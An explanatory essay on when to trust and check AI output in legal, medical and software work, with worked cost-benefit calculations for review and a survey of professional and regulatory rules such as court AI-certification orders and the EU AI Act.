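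A clinician told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning from the tool prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist later confirmed. The tool can therefore catch a serious problem that a clinician would have missed. But like *Mata v. Avianca*, this is a single case that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The comparison groups in Nairobi are more useful because they let researchers estimate how much better or worse clinicians do with the tool overall.

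### How many safe uses are enough

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Suppose the chance of a severe error is *p* each time someone uses a system, and that errors occur independently. The chance of seeing none in *n* uses is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one in 1,000 uses produces a severe error, the chance of 3,000 uses without one is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If someone has carefully checked 3,000 uses and found no severe errors, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. More generally, after *n* uses without a severe error, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

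Reviewers of the later Nairobi trial attributed no serious harm to the tool among the 4,693 patients whose clinicians used it. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool could cause anywhere from no serious harms a year to about 250. Agweyu and colleagues therefore warn that their trial was too small to rule out rare harms. It was also too small to measure how many serious harms the tool prevents, which could be a larger number.

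A lawyer who files 50 briefs a year would need 60 years to reach 3,000. A large firm could reach that number much sooner, but only if somebody checked every brief thoroughly. If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors, the firm needs about 6,000 briefs without a detected error to support the same conclusion. If reviewers catch every severe error and find one, the firm needs about 4,700 briefs in total. The calculation also assumes that the system and the work stay the same. When a supplier replaces the model, the old record is no longer direct evidence about the new model, even if the new model is probably better.

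## Deciding what professional work to delegate

A law firm that knows how often a model makes mistakes still has to decide what to do with each file. It can send out the model's draft unchecked, pay somebody to check it, or give the work to a professional instead. The choice depends on how common unusual files are and whether staff can recognise them in advance. It also depends on how much harm an error does, what a check costs, how many errors a check catches, and how well professionals do the same work now.

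### When a check is worth its cost

A check saves money only if the draft contains an error and the checker notices it. It is therefore worth checking a file when

chance of error × chance the checker catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a firm handles 1,000 files a year, and the model makes an error in 1% of the 950 routine files and 20% of the 50 unusual ones. That comes to 9.5 errors in the routine files and 10 in the unusual ones, so just over half of the errors are in the 5% of files that are unusual. Checking a file costs $50 and catches 70% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $5,000.

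Checking an unusual file saves an average of $700 (20% × 70% × $5,000), well above the $50 cost. Checking a routine file saves only $35.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors that get through | Total if an error costs $5,000 | Total if an error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 19.5 | $97,500 | $195,000 |
| Check every file | $50,000 | 5.85 | $79,250 | $108,500 |
| Check only unusual files | $2,500 | 12.5 | $65,000 | $127,500 |

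If an error costs $10,000, checking a routine file saves the firm $70, so it should check every file. If an error costs less than about $7,100, checking a routine file costs more than it saves.

If an error costs $5,000 but staff can't tell which files are unusual, the firm should also check everything. A file picked at random has a 1.95% chance of containing an error, so checking it prevents an average loss of about $68. The firm loses $14,250 a year because staff can't recognise the unusual files, so it could pay up to about $14 a file to have them sorted perfectly. If staff never flag a routine file by mistake, checking only the flagged files is cheaper than checking everything as long as they recognise at least 29 of the 50 unusual ones. Staff can easily notice a foreign party or a missing document, but they may miss an odd clause in an ordinary-looking lease.

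The catch rate is probably the hardest number to estimate, and it may fall when a reviewer reads hundreds of correct drafts in a row. If checking every file lowered it from 70% to 50%, the total cost would be $98,750, slightly more than the cost of checking nothing. A firm can estimate its catch rate by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many its reviewers find.

The average cost of an error can also be misleading. Suppose 49 errors cost $1,000 each and one costs $200,000, for an average of just under $5,000. A checker who finds 35 of the 50 but misses the expensive one has caught 70% of the errors and prevented only 14% of the loss. Reviewers should therefore look first for the errors that would do the most damage, such as a wrong filing deadline or a wrong dose.

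A firm that stops checking routine files also stops learning how often they contain errors. In the example, checking them becomes worthwhile once their error rate passes about 1.4%, which could happen if the supplier changes the model. Checking a random sample helps the firm notice such a rise, but slowly. Three hundred checks would find about two errors at the old rate and four at twice that rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

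The firm also has to compare the model with its own staff. Suppose a professional charges $300 to handle an unusual file and makes an error 5% of the time. The model's draft costs almost nothing, checking it costs $50, and 6% of checked drafts still contain an error. If each error costs $5,000, the professional costs $550 a file on average and the checked draft $350, so the firm should use the model even though it is slightly less accurate. If an error costs more than $25,000, the professional is the better choice. The cost of an error has to include the client's losses, because a firm that counted only its own likely penalty would check too little.

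### A citation, a diagnosis and a change to a program

A lawyer can check that a cited case exists in perhaps two minutes using a legal database, which catches nearly every invented case. At $300 an hour, each check costs $10. American courts typically order lawyers who cite invented cases to pay $3,000. Even if that were the only cost, the check would be worthwhile whenever the chance that a case was invented was above one in 300.

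A lawyer has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. If reading it takes 20 minutes, costs $100 and catches 80% of misdescribed cases, and a missed one costs $20,000, then reading is worthwhile when the chance that the case is misdescribed is above about 0.6%. A lawyer who considered only cost might skip reading a case cited in passing for a familiar rule, but not the case on which the whole argument depends.

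A diagnosis is much harder to delegate when the patient's symptoms are unusual. A heart attack can cause nausea and tiredness without chest pain, so it may look like a routine stomach complaint. A doctor who reads the same notes may make the same mistake as the model. The best check may be a blood test, or waiting to see whether the patient improves, but waiting is far more dangerous with a heart attack than with a cold.

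It may therefore be better for the doctor to make the diagnosis and the model to check it, as GPT-4o did at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. The same rule applies to this arrangement. Suppose one visit in 100 involves an unusual presentation, the doctor misses 30% of these, the model catches half of the misses, and each miss costs $20,000. The model then saves an average of $30 a visit. Reading its comments takes about $5 worth of the doctor's time, so the arrangement saves money as long as false alarms cost less than $25 a visit. It would lose money if more than one visit in four led to an unnecessary $100 test. The doctor should write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's comments, so that wrong advice is less likely to influence the diagnosis.

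Code covered by tests is much easier to delegate. The tests cost almost nothing to run, and programmers can often undo a bad change within minutes. But tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Suppose 10% of a model's changes contain a fault and the tests catch 90% of those. Then about 1.1% of the changes that pass are still faulty. If a programmer's review costs $100 and catches half of the remaining faults, it is worthwhile only when a fault would cost more than about $18,000. A company would therefore review changes to its payment system but perhaps not to a page showing the canteen menu.

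The calculation fails if the model also wrote the tests and got the task wrong. If a discount should apply after tax but the model applies it before, its tests may require the same wrong total, and the faulty program will pass them all. A person should check what the tests require, as mathematicians had to check that the theorem at the top of a Lean proof was the right one.

### Abstention and second opinions from models

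A model that can flag its likely errors can do some of the sorting that staff can't. Suppose it flags 40 of the firm's 50 unusual files and 10 of the routine ones. If the model still drafts the flagged files and someone checks those drafts, the total cost is about $71,650, compared with $79,250 for checking everything. If the model doesn't draft them, and a professional who is as accurate as the model is on routine files does them from scratch at $300 each, the total is $82,500. At these prices, the firm is better off having the model draft the files it flags.

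How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how confident the model is. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating how many people a lift can carry is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. Understating the lift's capacity would mostly inconvenience people. A firm could, for example, tell its model to flag any doubt about a limitation period but give its best guess about which colleague drafted an old memo.

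Many firms will be tempted to use a second model to check the first, because it costs far less than a person. How well this works depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model makes an error in 2% of files and the second misses 10% of errors. If the second model is equally likely to miss an error whatever its cause, 0.2% of files will have an undetected error. But suppose half of the first model's errors come from something that also misleads the second, such as a false statement repeated across the web. If the second model misses all of those and 10% of the rest, 1.1% of files will have an undetected error, and the second model will catch 45% of errors instead of 90%.

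Using models from different companies may help, but they have probably learned from much of the same text. A database of court judgments is a more independent check on a citation than any second model. A firm can measure the catch rate by collecting real errors that people found in the first model's work and counting how many the second model finds. This test leaves out errors that people overlooked, so it may overstate the second model's catch rate.

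### Bender's criteria and the cost of refusing

The checking rule aims to reduce the total harm from errors, but Bender sets further conditions. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, Bender (2023) listed the conditions under which using machine-written text would be acceptable. Either only the form of the language matters, or somebody can vet the content thoroughly and efficiently. Fluent wording must not mislead anyone, and people must be able to find and filter out prejudice and hateful content. The task must not call for originality, which limits the risk of plagiarism, and the user must protect private data. The developer must also have built the model with fair labour practices and without stealing data.

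She adds conditions for using such text safely. Users need clear documentation of the training data, and software that somebody has tested for the intended use and that will not change behind the scenes. They must label machine-written text clearly, and a person or organisation must be accountable for it. Her slides apply a shorter version of the criteria to medical tasks:

| Task for a clinician | Can verify accuracy | Can mitigate bias | Has time to do so |
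|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcription | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Writing a discharge summary | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Describing test results | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summarising a patient's visit | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |
| Help with diagnosis | No | No | Not rated |

Bender rejects diagnostic assistants, robot therapists and medical question-answering for patients, but thinks patients could verify what they get from a conversational interface to a database of vetted information. She concludes that vetting takes so much time and expertise that a model's output is "almost never useful in a high-stakes setting". In 2023 she suggested that two uses outside medicine, practice partners for language learners and characters in computer games, might meet her criteria, though she asked whether they were worth the environmental and social harms.

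Trials can show whether vetting takes too long, and later results count against "almost never". AI tools made law students more productive in most assignments, and Google's AMIE nearly halved the share of cardiologists' assessments with a significant error. But Bender's list also includes criteria that error counts don't measure, so a model could give perfect legal advice and still fail her test on labour or stolen data.

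Her demand for thorough vetting also conflicts with the checking rule. In the worked example, the cheapest policy leaves 950 files unchecked and lets through 9.5 errors. A client harmed by one of those errors could reasonably ask why nobody had checked the file. Saving $14,250 would be a poor reason on its own, but the firm would have a better one if it could show that its clients suffered fewer errors than before it used the model.

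Refusing to use a tool can also harm people. If the cardiologists' results held for 1,000 similar patients, a hospital that rejected the system would have about 110 more assessments with a significant error. Nobody would record those errors as AI failures, but the patients would be just as badly off. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the realistic alternative to a model may be no advice at all, so a good lawyer is the wrong comparison.

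This argument is strong only if the tool has beaten current practice under realistic conditions. A high exam score is not enough. In the Oxford trial, members of the public did no better with models than without them, even though the models had answered well on their own. A fault in a popular model could also affect patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients. A hospital can accept the argument and still meet Bender's demand for accountability by naming someone who is responsible for the system and can switch it off.

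### What professional rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread the whole set. This is close to the checking rule, because the lawyer uses the sample to estimate the chance of error. The opinion also requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. The opinion is guidance, and state authorities set the binding rules.

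Courts have left lawyers less choice about whether to delegate citation checks. In November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit adopted a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify, for filings prepared with AI, that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation, as Henderson reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). From the start of 2027, the court can punish a violation by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose fines or make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees.

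When the Tenth Circuit proposed the rule in September, no other federal appeals court had one like it, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, citing Reuters. The Fifth Circuit had dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept receiving AI-assisted filings that nobody had checked properly.

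Other courts have introduced similar duties. Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify evidence that AI tools produce, and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A federal trial court in eastern Texas used to require only people without lawyers to verify AI-generated material, but its chief judge extended the duty to everyone in October 2025, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

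Judges also differ on who has to certify what. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. This could prompt lawyers to disclose AI use they would otherwise not think to mention, though someone who copied a case from an AI answer in search results may not realise they used AI. The order allows the filer or another person to review the machine-written passages. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) covers a stricter requirement.

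These rules give the person who decides whether to check more to lose from an error, so they should encourage checking even when the error would mostly harm the client. They do less to prevent misdescribed cases, because a lawyer can truthfully certify that a case exists and is quoted accurately while still misrepresenting what the court decided.

American law on medical software also emphasises the professional's ability to check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The facts and guidelines a language model cites are a better basis for such a review than its account of its own reasoning.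 In Britain, the General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

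These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some work in courts. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

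Even then, much professional use will fall outside the duty. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes systems as high-risk if they draft judgments or pick precedents to fit the facts of a judge's case. It excludes software that only transcribes hearings. A system can also be exempt if it compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft has missed, without suggesting the answers. The category covers tools for judges and for alternative dispute resolution, so it would not normally include a solicitor's ordinary research tool.

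Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on developers and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. The trial in which doctors trained to use AI did worse when it gave faulty advice supports their concern. Telling doctors about the bias does little to prevent it if their hospital gives them only 30 seconds per case.

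The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act doesn't require this for software that drafts judgments, although in Hannah Payne's case a judge signed an order containing a prosecutor's false citations.
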